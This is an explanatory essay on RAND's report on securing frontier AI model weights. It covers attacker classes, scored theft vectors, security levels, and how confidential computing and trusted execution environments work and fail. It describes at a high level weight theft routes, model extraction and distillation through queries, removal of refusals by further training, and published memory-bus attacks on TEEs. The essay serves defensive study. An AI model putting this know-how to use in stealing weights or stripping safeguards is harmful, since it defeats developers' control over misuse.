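# RAND's Securing AI Model Weights and the limits of confidential computing

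## The report's attackers, attack routes and five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* is a research report on how AI companies can stop outsiders and their own staff from stealing their most capable models. RAND, a nonprofit research organisation in Santa Monica, California, published it in May 2024 and lightly revised it in June. Sella Nevo, director of RAND's Meselson Center, wrote it with RAND colleagues Ajay Karpur, Jeff Alstott, Yogev Bar-On and Henry Bradley, and with Dan Lahav of the security firm Pattern Labs. An interim version, published in 2023, listed 40 distinct ways to steal a model, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. The final version lists 38.

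By 2024 several AI companies had published policies that tied the strength of their safeguards to the danger a model might pose. These policies often named the kinds of attacker a model should withstand, but RAND thought they lacked concrete plans for withstanding them. The report is meant to fill that gap with a shared vocabulary for companies and governments, so that "secure against criminals" or "secure against a foreign state" refers to defenses a security team can build.

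### Why weights

Model weights are the learned numbers that encode what an AI model can do. RAND cites estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, not counting the data and research behind them. Using the weights cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments) at the time, so a thief who copied them would avoid almost all of the expense.

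The thief also escapes the developer's control, as Nevo explained in an interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024). A developer can watch for misuse on its own servers, but not on other people's machines. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a little further training removes the refusals. Nevo was less worried about lost commercial advantage than about somebody using a stolen model "to do something terrible", and for that purpose it hardly matters that the developer has a better model a few months later.

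Weights are also easier to guard than the other things worth stealing. The file runs to terabytes, so copying it takes time and leaves traces, and few people need to read all of it. An engineer can memorize a model's architecture. RAND therefore left out architecture, training data and source code. It also excluded misuse through a model's ordinary interface and any model whose developer had already released the weights. Two capable models had leaked by then, Meta's Llama in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024. Nevo did not consider either leak much of a test of security, since both companies had shared copies freely.

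### How RAND gathered its evidence

The report is based mainly on interviews with 32 experts (31 according to its conclusion). Eight were senior security staff at frontier AI companies and six held other senior posts there. Another six worked on information security for governments, six were prominent in the security industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier AI organisations, and two specialised in insider threats. RAND also reviewed academic papers, government documents, commercial security reports and press coverage.

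The team used this material to compile a list of attack vectors, meaning distinct ways to advance towards stealing the weights. It included a vector if it found a real case of its use, if most of the experts who commented on it called it new but likely, or if several experts attested that real cases existed out of public view. The experts then estimated how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker. After seeing the provisional scores, they raised objections and debated some of the scores in workshops.

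The scores are less precise than a table of whole numbers suggests. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. RAND describes the scores as a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion, not a mathematical average. The team overrode an expert only when the expert called an attack infeasible for a class of attacker that had already carried it out.

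### Five classes of attacker

RAND grades attacking operations into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5. The figures are rough ceilings.

| Class | Typical operation | People and time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempt | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
| OC2 | Professional, opportunistic effort | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access |
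| OC3 | Crime syndicate, or an insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major infrastructure; an insider has less of everything except access |
| OC4 | Standard operation by a leading cyber-capable institution | 100 people from several professions, a year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications |
| OC5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

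Each class has all the capacities of the classes below it. The classes describe operations rather than organisations, so one country can fall into more than one class. The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. Nevo compared OC4 to a country's army and OC5 to its special forces.

OC3 covers two different kinds of attacker, a criminal gang and a disgruntled researcher. RAND groups them because defending against either costs about the same, and because in both cases the defender has to assume the attacker is already past the outer defences.

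The budgets are easy to misread, particularly in the lower rows of the table. A state that has already found a flaw in a common browser can reuse it, so one more operation may cost far less than an outsider would pay to develop the same capability from scratch.

### Thirty-eight attack vectors and their odds

RAND scores every vector from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20 per cent, 2 means 20 to 40 per cent, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80 per cent. The 38 vectors fall into nine categories, and the table below gives one example from each.

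| Category (number of vectors) | Example | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code (4) | Finding and exploiting a zero-day, a flaw still unknown to the software's maker | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Compromising credentials (4) | Social engineering, such as tricking staff into giving up a password | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining access control (4) | A backdoor planted in a security product | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
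| Bypassing the main security system (3) | A second, less secure copy of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| AI-specific attacks (5) | Model extraction, reconstructing weights from a model's answers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks (3) | Side-channel attacks, inferring secrets from traces such as power use | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Unauthorised physical access (7) | Penetration of physical hardware security | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
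| Supply chain (3) | Compromising services or equipment the company uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Human intelligence (5) | Bribing an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Most of these attack routes are familiar from ordinary security work. The breach of the password manager LastPass began when attackers exploited a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer, more than two years after a patch came out. In the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, a group that investigators link to Russian intelligence inserted a backdoor into a software company's updates. About 18,000 organisations installed the compromised updates, and the attackers picked more than 200 of them to exploit further.

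RAND lists three assumptions behind the scores in a box beside the table. The victim is an average technology company with only the basic protections of the lowest security level. If an attack targets a specific defence, the victim also has that defence. An attack counts as successful if it brings the attacker meaningfully closer to the weights, even if the theft needs several more steps.

So the 5 for social engineering at OC3 applies to a poorly defended company and is little guide to the risk at a well-defended one. The 2 for penetration of physical hardware security at OC4 applies to a company that already has the protected hardware. Neither score is the probability of losing the weights, because a theft may take several steps. An operation that needs three independent steps, each with a 70 per cent chance of success, succeeds about a third of the time.

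However, each score covers a single operation, and RAND notes that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. A score of 1, which RAND describes as "likely infeasible", could mean a 5 per cent chance of success. At that rate, twenty independent attempts would have about a 64 per cent chance of at least one success. Real attempts on the same target are not independent, because they face the same defences, but a great many amateurs could try.

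### From scores to security levels

The five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to the five classes of attacker. RAND says a system at SL1 "can likely thwart" amateurs, and uses the same phrase for most professional opportunists at SL2, crime syndicates or insiders at SL3, and most standard operations by leading institutions at SL4. RAND makes a weaker claim for SL5, where a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

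For each level, RAND lists the measures it estimates are the minimum needed to reach it. These benchmarks are cumulative. SL1 includes multifactor authentication and basic staff training. SL2 keeps the weights on servers and off employees' own machines. SL3 adds an insider-threat programme and two independent layers of security. SL4 raises the number of layers to four and adds confidential computing, which protects data while a processor is working on it. RAND says the benchmarks are guidance, not a standard to certify against.

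The scores help decide which security level a measure belongs to. A defence against a given vector enters at the lowest level whose matching attacker scores above 1. For example, penetration of physical hardware security, which means getting secrets out of a device built to resist tampering, scores 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3 for OC1 to OC5. Defences against it therefore enter at SL4, and a company that only wants to keep out criminals can skip them.

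RAND applied the rule flexibly. For example, eavesdropping and wiretaps already score 2 at OC3, but a requirement to protect the weight storage itself against eavesdropping first appears at SL4. The team also considered how measures interact and how much redundancy a system needs, and settled the lists through rounds of consultation.

How many vectors are open only to states? The report has three answers. The text says eight are likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 and feasible for OC4 or OC5. A count of the rows in the scoring table gives nine:

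- intentional backdoors in access control
- model extraction
- side-channel attacks
- evasion of physical access controls
- penetration of physical hardware security
- armed break-in
- military takeover
- candidate placement (getting an agent hired)
- organisational leverage attacks

Military takeover is the only one of the nine vectors that stays at 1 for OC4 and rises at OC5, so the eight may be a count of those that rise at OC4. The "about a dozen" in a summary figure is harder to explain. The difference doesn't affect the benchmarks, but the table is the better source for anyone quoting the number.

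### Where the experts disagreed

The experts disagreed more as the attackers got stronger. They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, differed over details at SL3, and disagreed about the basics at SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 benchmark was sufficient against every attacker, including states, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo said the optimistic view, that standard industry practice keeps out even the best state operations, was "pretty clearly disqualified by the evidence". The breaches RAND lists at American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft support him. He thought the pessimistic view, that these operations can steal any secret they want, was slightly overstated, because states are known to have wanted some secrets and failed to get them. He saw "huge uncertainty" between the two views.

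Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A tally of public cases would therefore understate what states can do, which is a good reason to rely on expert testimony, but outsiders can't check that testimony. The experts were especially divided on side-channel attacks and access to zero-days at scale, and the table doesn't show whether the 2 for side-channel attacks at OC4 is a shared estimate or a compromise between people who thought 1 and people who thought 4.

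Experts agreed more about the danger from insiders than about how to reduce it. Some insisted that a company cannot secure its weights without cutting the number of people authorised to access them, perhaps to the low tens. Others called that unnecessary or unworkable. Nevo's arithmetic supports cutting access. If 50 employees have full read access and the company is 98 per cent confident in each of them, the chance that none of them leaks the weights is about 36 per cent.

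### AI-assisted discovery of software flaws

The scores date from mid-2024, and RAND warned that some would become outdated. It put an asterisk on seven vectors that could change very rapidly: social engineering, password cracking and all five AI-specific attacks. It did not mark the vectors for finding and exploiting ordinary software flaws. But Jason Clinton, Anthropic's security chief and one of the experts RAND thanks, told VentureBeat around the time of the interim version that such flaws would become far easier to find, and that within a year or two everyone would be patching every day.

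He was right about the direction. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how a reporter with no coding experience used two free AI models to find a real flaw in a WordPress plugin with more than 40,000 active installations. The work took six hours, well inside the OC1 limits. OpenAI's models also helped professionals find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, according to *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (The Hacker News, 2026). *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Google's finding that flaws discovered by AI are more likely to let an attacker run code remotely.

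The price of exploits has also changed. The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026) reported that an OpenAI pipeline reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities and wrote 948 working exploits for $1.2 million. That is slightly more than an OC3 budget, but the average exploit cost about $1,270, so an OC2 budget of $10,000 would cover seven. These exploits only raise the privileges of someone already on the machine, and OpenAI has models that an amateur may lack.

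Criminals and states are already using such tools. According to Google, one AI framework has turned flaws into working attacks on real targets (Arghire, 2026, *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*). It analyses security patches and generates exploits from them (Laurente-Ticong, 2026, *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*). That shortens the time a company has to install a patch, and the SL1 benchmark requires only "moderately frequent" updates.

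The weakest attackers can therefore probably do more with software than RAND's table indicates. The most doubtful score is the 1 for amateurs finding and exploiting a zero-day. Otto's flaw isn't enough to show that this score is wrong, because finding a flaw in a WordPress plugin is very different from reaching a model's weights, and Otto chose the plugin partly because experts already scrutinise Linux closely. If the score were 2, the matching defences would move from SL2 to SL1 under RAND's rule.

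The framework is still in use. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended it from weights to research know-how and reprinted the five attacker classes with the same budgets. Their experts rated software supply chain compromises as feasible even for OC1, whereas the 2024 table gives OC1 a score of 1 for attacks through code that a company builds into its own. The two ratings are not strictly comparable because they concern different targets. All of this evidence is about software rather than the physical vectors, where an attacker first has to reach the machine.

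## How confidential computing works and what the report requires of it

An AI company can encrypt its weights in storage and when sending them over a network. RAND wants at least 128-bit encryption for both at SL1, and 256-bit encryption in storage at SL2. These measures do not protect the weights while the model is running, because the processor needs them unencrypted in its memory to compute with them. According to elsiejang1's online explainer *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, the software that can normally read that memory includes the operating system, the cloud provider's administrative tools and the hypervisor, a program that lets several virtual machines share one server. An attacker who controls any of these can copy the weights without breaking any encryption.

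One conceivable fix is homomorphic encryption, which would let a server run a model without decrypting its weights. The server adds and multiplies encrypted numbers and gets the right answer in encrypted form. Secrecy would then depend on mathematics rather than on who built the chip. But each operation takes far more computation than the ordinary version, and a large model needs many billions of operations for each token. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), such methods are not yet mature enough for inference (running a trained model).

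In confidential computing, the processor decrypts the weights only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the hardware that other software on the machine should be unable to read or change.

### One request, step by step

Designs differ, but a typical system works like this:

1. The company stores the weights as an encrypted file. The cloud provider may hold the file, but not the key.
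2. A server starts a TEE, often in the form of a "confidential virtual machine". The hardware blocks the operating system and hypervisor from reading its memory and turns off debugging tools. As each piece of software loads, the hardware records a measurement of it, which works like a fingerprint.
3. The hardware lists the measurements in a document and signs it, using a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip. This is attestation. The company, or a key service acting for it, checks the signature and compares the measurements with the expected ones. Altered code produces a different measurement and fails the check.
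4. If everything matches, the key service releases the decryption key to the TEE. In another design the TEE generates the key itself.
5. The TEE decrypts the weights and loads them for use.
6. A user's prompt arrives in encrypted form. The TEE decrypts it and runs the model.
7. The TEE encrypts the model's response and sends it to the user. Nothing else should come out.

The first five steps happen when the server starts, and only the last two repeat with each prompt.

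The fifth step is difficult because large models run mainly on accelerators such as graphics processing units (GPUs), which are separate from the central processor (CPU). A TEE that covers only the CPU would leave the weights exposed on the accelerator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to use an accelerator that has its own TEE. The accelerator can hold the key, in which case the CPU passes along data it can't read. Or the CPU can decrypt the weights in its own TEE and encrypt them again for the accelerator. For accelerators without a TEE, the white paper describes a less secure fallback that attaches the accelerator to the CPU's TEE.

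With such a system, the company that owns the weights no longer has to trust the cloud provider's administrators or most of the software on the server, but it must trust the chipmaker, the key service and anyone who can change the key service's rules. If the secret used to sign attestations leaks, an attacker can forge one and ask the key service for the key.

Attestation shows which program is running inside the TEE, but it can't show that the program is well made. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) includes this limit in its definition of a trusted computer, which aims to guarantee that a "correctly constructed" program does what it is told. A TEE also doesn't keep the service running. ksayid notes in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing* that the host can always crash the system, though that alone doesn't give anyone the weights.

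### RAND's three conditions

The SL4 benchmark lists "Confidential computing (when available)". People use the technology for many purposes, such as hiding patients' records from a cloud provider, so RAND adds three conditions meant to ensure that it protects model weights.

**The TEE must include protections against physical attacks.** Otherwise a bribed technician, or a spy who gets into the data centre, can try to bypass the software protections by reading the memory chips or the wires between them. RAND noted that GPUs did not offer this protection at the time, citing Nertney's 2023 NVIDIA white paper, *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*.

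**The key that encrypts the weights must be generated inside the TEE and stay there.** If a copy exists elsewhere, a thief can steal that copy and the encrypted weights without attacking the TEE. Read literally, this requirement rules out the common arrangement in which an outside service holds the key and releases it after attestation. It is also awkward for a company that runs one model on thousands of machines, because each TEE needs its own encrypted copy of the weights and a way to receive them. The SL4 entry doesn't explain how the weights get there, although SL3 already requires several people to approve any full copy.

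**The TEE must run only prespecified, audited and signed code.** That code may decrypt the weights, run inference and output the model's response, but it must not output the weights or the key. Otherwise, the hardware could protect a program that leaks the weights, perhaps in ways that aren't obvious. The examples in RAND's discussion of SL3 include a function that returns a single weight on request, which an attacker can call repeatedly to extract the whole model. Code that lets an engineer run the model with any loss function (the formula that scores its errors) is also easy to abuse.

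The third condition applies only to inference. Training changes the weights, and some research needs to inspect them directly, so neither fits a TEE whose only output is a model's response. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also limit their design to inference, and warn that an insecure backup of the weights elsewhere may defeat it. For models that need SL4 or above, they suggest that the owner may want to make the weights inaccessible even to itself from the start of training.

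### Urgent but not ready

Many of RAND's experts independently called confidential computing a strategic next step, and others agreed. Only one other subject, modern and well-implemented security infrastructure, drew the same "overwhelming agreement". RAND listed confidential computing among eight urgent priorities for AI companies, but described the technology as "still nascent and not production-ready".

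These statements are mostly compatible, because experts can agree that a technology matters before it is ready to use. RAND said that most, but not all, of the eight priorities were feasible within about a year, and it singled out confidential computing as more challenging than the other seven. The priority was also only to "incorporate" confidential computing, which is less than meeting all three SL4 conditions. A company could have started running models in GPU TEEs within a year and gained real protection against a hacked hypervisor.

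The physical condition is harder to reconcile with the timetable. If no GPU met it in 2024, no company could fully satisfy the SL4 entry on GPUs. "When available" seems to excuse the company, but RAND doesn't say whether hardware that meets only two of the three conditions counts as available. The sensible reading is that a company should use what exists and make up for the missing protection with other measures.

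"Not production-ready" was a fair description of the H100, the first GPU to support confidential computing, though RAND's source for its limits, Nertney's paper, was old. The paper accompanied an early-access release in July 2023 and advised developers to use only representative data and code, nothing secret. NVIDIA made the feature generally available in February 2024, three months before RAND published, but the release notes still listed serious gaps. The system could not replace its encryption keys during a session, so users who worried about an attacker collecting encrypted traffic had to shut down and restart their virtual machines. An application would also crash when it ran out of initialization vectors, the numbers that keep one encrypted message distinct from the next.

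*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, who ranked implementing confidential computing fourth in importance among priorities for AI security. The ranking suggests that people in the field still considered this work important and unfinished two years after *Securing AI Model Weights*, though the evidence is not fully independent because Nevo and Lahav co-wrote both reports.

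### The other SL4 measures

Confidential computing is one of dozens of measures in the SL4 benchmark. Several others apply to the same machines:

- **Isolated storage.** The company keeps weights only in protected setups, each physically separate from the outside world. A setup can be one device or an entire data centre. RAND suspects that standard cloud services can't provide this.
- **Hardware limits on output.** Narrow cables, for example, cap the data that can leave a setup at a small share of the weights' size, such as 5 per cent a year.
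- **Special-purpose interfaces.** All traffic passes through simple hardware that can't run arbitrary code and accepts only requests for inference or, if necessary, training.
- **Delayed changes.** Any change to the code that controls access to the weights waits at least 24 hours, so that several people can see it and object.
- **Audited hardware.** The company uses only devices whose source code has passed an audit. RAND called GPUs and network cards a particularly large gap.

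The last requirement also affects confidential computing, since a TEE on a GPU depends on the GPU's firmware. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes an attempt to work out, from fragmented public information, how NVIDIA's system functions. The only open-source component was the kernel module, which runs in the server's operating system. The researchers had to rely on reasoned speculation for some of the rest, so a customer with the same information has to trust NVIDIA's account of much of the design.

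The output limit is very strict. For a one-terabyte model, 5 per cent a year is about 1.6 kilobytes a second, or roughly 260 English words. A popular chatbot would need a great many setups at that rate. An attacker who controlled the output of twenty setups could steal a full copy within a year by leaking a different 5 per cent through each. RAND says the threshold needs more research, and its experts argued heatedly over whether such limits work and how much they would hurt legitimate use.

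Still, the bandwidth limit and the TEE complement each other well. If a hacker defeats the TEE over the network, they still have to send the weights out over a connection with limited bandwidth. Stealing the server avoids that limit, but the thief then faces a TEE that is supposed to resist physical attack.

SL4 requires four independent security layers, each of which should hold even if all the others have failed completely. Testers attack each layer separately, and the whole system fails the test if any layer fails. RAND wants this redundancy because a state may know of many undisclosed flaws at once. Confidential computing could supply one of the four layers, but a company that relied on it alone would fall well short of SL4.

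### The hardware since 2024

On the H100, the GPU and CPU exchange data through a "bounce buffer", a region of ordinary memory that other software on the server can read. The confidential virtual machine encrypts the data before putting it there, and the GPU copies it into its own memory and decrypts it. Everything inside the GPU is then unencrypted, according to Edgeless Systems, a confidential-computing vendor. The GPU protects the weights in its memory only by blocking outside access. It also disables performance counters, which could otherwise reveal something about the computation. elsiejang1 adds that some control data in the traffic between the CPU and GPU stays unencrypted and that the timing of transfers could leak information.

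NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, can avoid using the bounce buffer. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur's *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (2025), it can encrypt the direct link between CPU and GPU in hardware, which also guards against physical attacks on that link. The CPU and any switch between the two chips must also support the feature. Blackwell also encrypts traffic between GPUs, which matters because the largest models don't fit on a single GPU. elsiejang1 writes that the H100's generation could not support confidential computing for large-scale training, and that Blackwell is only beginning to remove that limit.

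The Vera Rubin generation, announced in January 2026, extends the protection to a whole rack. VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every bus across 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the network connecting the GPUs. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* describes it as the first platform to do so at this scale. The platform has since entered production, and Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists eleven cloud providers, including Microsoft Azure, that are adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing.

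"Not production-ready" is therefore out of date for NVIDIA's hardware, but that doesn't show that the hardware meets the physical condition. Encrypting the buses should stop someone from reading the weights off the wires between chips, but it doesn't by itself protect unencrypted weights inside a GPU's package. ksayid says NVIDIA's system doesn't defend against someone opening the package and probing its memory.

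The slowdown from confidential computing depends on the workload. According to Edgeless Systems, the main source of overhead on the H100 appears to be encrypted traffic between the CPU and GPU. A chatbot whose weights stay on the GPU should therefore slow down only slightly, because only prompts and responses cross the link, while a job that constantly moves data between the two should slow down more. Blackwell's direct link should help the second kind of job because it removes a round of copying.

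As of early 2026, other companies' chips were behind NVIDIA's. A Google representative told elsiejang1 at an October 2025 workshop that TPUs, Google's own AI chips, did not yet support confidential computing. The latest TPUs check their own firmware at start-up. Amazon can verify the software on a server before releasing the key to a model's weights, but public documentation showed no memory encryption on its Trainium and Inferentia chips comparable to NVIDIA's system. AMD's GPUs had no TEE of their own and relied on a link to the CPU's. Anthropic runs its models on Google, Amazon and NVIDIA chips. A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so they are only as secure as the least protected chip that holds them.

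## Attacks that confidential computing does not stop

RAND says little about why confidential computing might fall short. Its SL4 benchmark specifies a TEE that resists physical attacks, and RAND notes that "current implementations of confidential computing in GPUs do not". RAND places confidential computing at SL4 and asks for more specialised hardware at SL5. This suggests that RAND did not expect confidential computing to be enough against OC5 operations, but that is an inference.

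Nevo was more direct in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, published in August 2024. He said of confidential computing systems, "I don't think they're sufficient for some actors". He didn't name the actors, but he had just mentioned that RAND recommends the technology at SL4, so he probably meant OC5. He also called it "an incredible step forward" and wanted companies to adopt it. But he worried that people would treat it as a complete solution, and he listed several attacks it doesn't stop.

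The first column below gives Nevo's list. The other two columns are inferences from how the technology works.

| Limit | Assumption it breaks | Could better hardware repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| Invasive or prolonged physical access | Nobody opens the device or taps its wiring | Partly, by making the device harder to open or tap |
| Side channels | An observer learns only the program's output | Partly, by reducing what leaks |
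| Compromised hardware supply | The chip matches an honest design | Only if the buyer can check the chip |
| People who set up the system and sign its code | The approved code is safe | Partly, by limiting what any approved code can output |
| Model extraction and distillation | Answers reveal too little to copy the model | No |
| Misuse of the model in place | People with access have acceptable purposes | No |

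### Physical access

Nevo said that TEEs are not meant to withstand an attacker who has long-term access to the machine or uses invasive techniques. The H100, then the only GPU with confidential computing, left physical attacks out of its threat model entirely. (A threat model is a designer's statement of which attacks a product should resist.)

RAND's examples of invasive techniques include removing a chip's cover to study it, freezing memory so its contents survive a restart, and firing a laser at a transistor to make it malfunction. According to RAND, probably only large organisations that carry out physical attacks at scale, including skilled state actors, develop this expertise.

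*Securing AI Model Weights* scores penetration of physical hardware security at 2 for OC4 (a 20 to 40 per cent chance of success) and 3 for OC5 (40 to 60 per cent), even when the device has physical protection. These odds fit the placement at SL4 quite well, because such protection would stop most standard state operations but only about half of the top-priority ones.

However, RAND's score covers protected devices such as smartcards, hardware security modules (HSMs, which use secret keys without releasing them) and similar processors, not GPU TEEs. A GPU without physical protection should be easier to break into than any of these. On the other hand, RAND assumes that the rest of the company has only SL1 security, and an attacker would have more trouble reaching a device in a well-guarded building.

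### Side channels

Nevo's example of a side-channel attack targets RSA, a common encryption method. An efficient way to compute RSA uses multiplication and squaring, which consume different amounts of electricity. Someone who tracks the electricity use can work out the numbers involved and break the encryption within minutes.

A side channel too slow to leak a model's weights could still leak the key that decrypts them. According to RAND, many people consider it infeasible to leak a whole model this way because the weights are so large and side channels are so slow. At one bit per second, leaking a one-terabyte model, which contains 8 trillion bits, would take about 250,000 years, but leaking a 256-bit key would take a little over four minutes. The attacker could then decrypt any copy of the weights encrypted with that key, including one stolen from ordinary storage.

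RAND's requirement that the key never leave the TEE doesn't solve this problem, because the TEE has to use the key and the leak comes from that use. The requirement does limit the damage if every TEE generates its own key, since a leaked key then decrypts only the copy of the weights encrypted for that machine. However, an attacker needs only one copy to steal the weights.

These attacks can be cheap. RAND cites researchers who extracted decryption keys from outside a room with $3,000 of equipment. It also considers AI accelerators more vulnerable than older kinds of chip because they are relatively new. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 research attack, HyperTheft, that extracted model weights themselves by observing encrypted data. Size therefore protects the weights of a very large model better than those of a small one.

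Nevo said that TEEs need extra side-channel defenses that the systems of the time lacked. Designers can add noise or make a computation take the same time regardless of the weights' values. RAND asks for both at SL5. These measures make attacks harder, but it is difficult to show that no information still leaks.

### Compromised chips and trusted people

Attestation can't show that a chip's manufacturer was honest, or that nobody altered the design before production. One precedent RAND cites is Operation Rubicon, in which the CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines. This gave them access to classified information from dozens of countries over several decades, and buying a newer Crypto AG machine would not have protected a customer.

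RAND gives attacks through an organisation's services and equipment a score of 5 for both OC4 and OC5, compared with 2 and 3 for hardware penetration. These scores don't show that the supply chain is an easier way past a TEE, because the 5 assumes a victim with SL1 security and the category includes printers, chat software and air conditioning as well as GPUs. Compromising one of these might bring an attacker closer to the weights without affecting the TEE. Planting a flaw in a leading chipmaker's TEE is a much more specific task, and RAND doesn't score it separately.

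Someone also has to decide which code the TEE will accept, and attestation won't detect a corrupt decision. An attacker with a stolen signing key may not even need to corrupt anyone. RAND notes that attackers have repeatedly stolen or abused Microsoft's code-signing keys. Requiring several people to review each change helps, and so does hardware that can't output the weights whatever code it runs, but the people who build and set up that hardware must still be trusted.

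### Attacks through permitted queries

A model running in a TEE still has to answer queries to be useful. Model extraction needs only these answers, so it doesn't require breaking the TEE. The same is true of distillation, in which the attacker trains a new model to imitate the answers.

RAND's experts disagreed widely about extraction, with views ranging from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible". RAND cites researchers who used ordinary access to recover one part of several OpenAI models, the embedding matrices. It also cites COMP-128-1, a mobile phone authentication algorithm that was designed to keep its key secret but revealed it through repeated use. Developers did not design current AI models to resist this kind of attack. However, a frontier model has vastly more to extract than one key, and an attacker would have to send a huge number of queries without attracting attention.

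The defences are limits on queries, small random changes to the outputs, and monitoring for suspicious patterns. Confidential computing may complicate monitoring. If a prompt stays encrypted until it reaches the TEE, any program that inspects it has to run there too, which adds to the code that someone must audit and sign.

Someone can use a model to help commit a crime without stealing its weights, and the TEE protects that conversation like any other. A company could therefore secure its weights perfectly and still have a dangerous model that people misuse.

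### When several layers share one weakness

RAND's main answer to the failure of any single defence is redundancy, with four independent security layers at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker had a 50 per cent chance of defeating each layer, the chance of defeating all of them would be 6.25 per cent with four layers and about 0.4 per cent with eight.

This calculation fails if one weakness can defeat several layers at once. Suppose there is also a 10 per cent chance that the attacker has a stolen attestation key or a backdoor in a common chip that opens every layer. The attacker's total chance of success is then about 15.6 per cent with four layers and 10.4 per cent with eight. Doubling the layers removes only about a third of the risk, because most of it comes from the shared weakness.

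A company could easily mistake its TEE, a key service that checks the TEE's attestations, and an access system running on the same maker's chips for three independent layers. By RAND's definition they are not independent, because one leaked attestation key could defeat the first two and a flaw in the chips could defeat all three.

### Attacks published since 2024

Researchers have since extracted attestation keys from real processors. Most of the attacks below target the CPU's encrypted memory. Intel's TEE systems are SGX, which protects individual programs, and TDX, which protects whole virtual machines. AMD's equivalent of TDX is SEV-SNP. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of memory.

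SecurityWeek reports that BadRAM broke AMD's protections in 2024 with $10 of equipment. It is a memory aliasing attack, which makes two addresses refer to the same memory so that an attacker can reach protected data through the second. Intel and AMD responded with firmware checks at start-up. Battering RAM, by researchers including the BadRAM team, gets around these checks with a device that creates the aliases while the machine is running, according to the conference abstract reposted by cysecstream (2026). Keysight (2025) compares Battering RAM with WireTap, a separate attack by Georgia Tech and Purdue University that observes memory traffic. The WireTap team then extended its work to DDR5, according to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026).

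| Attack | Products affected | Access needed | Equipment cost | What it exposed | Makers' reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | AMD SEV-SNP | The memory module, or in some cases only software | $10 | Data in protected memory | Firmware checks at start-up |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | A device at the memory slot and privileged software access | $50 | Protected data; it also defeated attestation | Out of scope; AMD plans no fix |
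| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX, with DDR4 | A device at the memory slot | Up to $1,000 | Protected data; it also defeated attestation | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5; NVIDIA indirectly | A device at the memory slot and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys; signing keys inside an AMD virtual machine | Out of scope; AMD plans no fix |

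Intel and AMD have consistently treated physical attacks of this type as out of scope. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel said that the DDR5 attack does not change this position, and listed the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon server processors and the newer Xeon 6 among the affected platforms. AMD took the same position on Battering RAM in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, and on TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

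*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the same design choice. Current server processors use deterministic memory encryption, so the same data at the same address looks the same when encrypted, as long as the key doesn't change. An attacker who can't decrypt the data can still recognise repetitions and learn from them. Intel's older SGX for personal computers varied the encryption with every write and resisted such attacks. Chuang and colleagues say the switch to deterministic encryption was meant to increase the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte.

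Better hardware could fix this weakness in the encryption, but it would probably limit the large memories that AI systems need. Existing processors will stay vulnerable, because Intel has indicated that it can't fix the encryption by updating the chip's built-in code.

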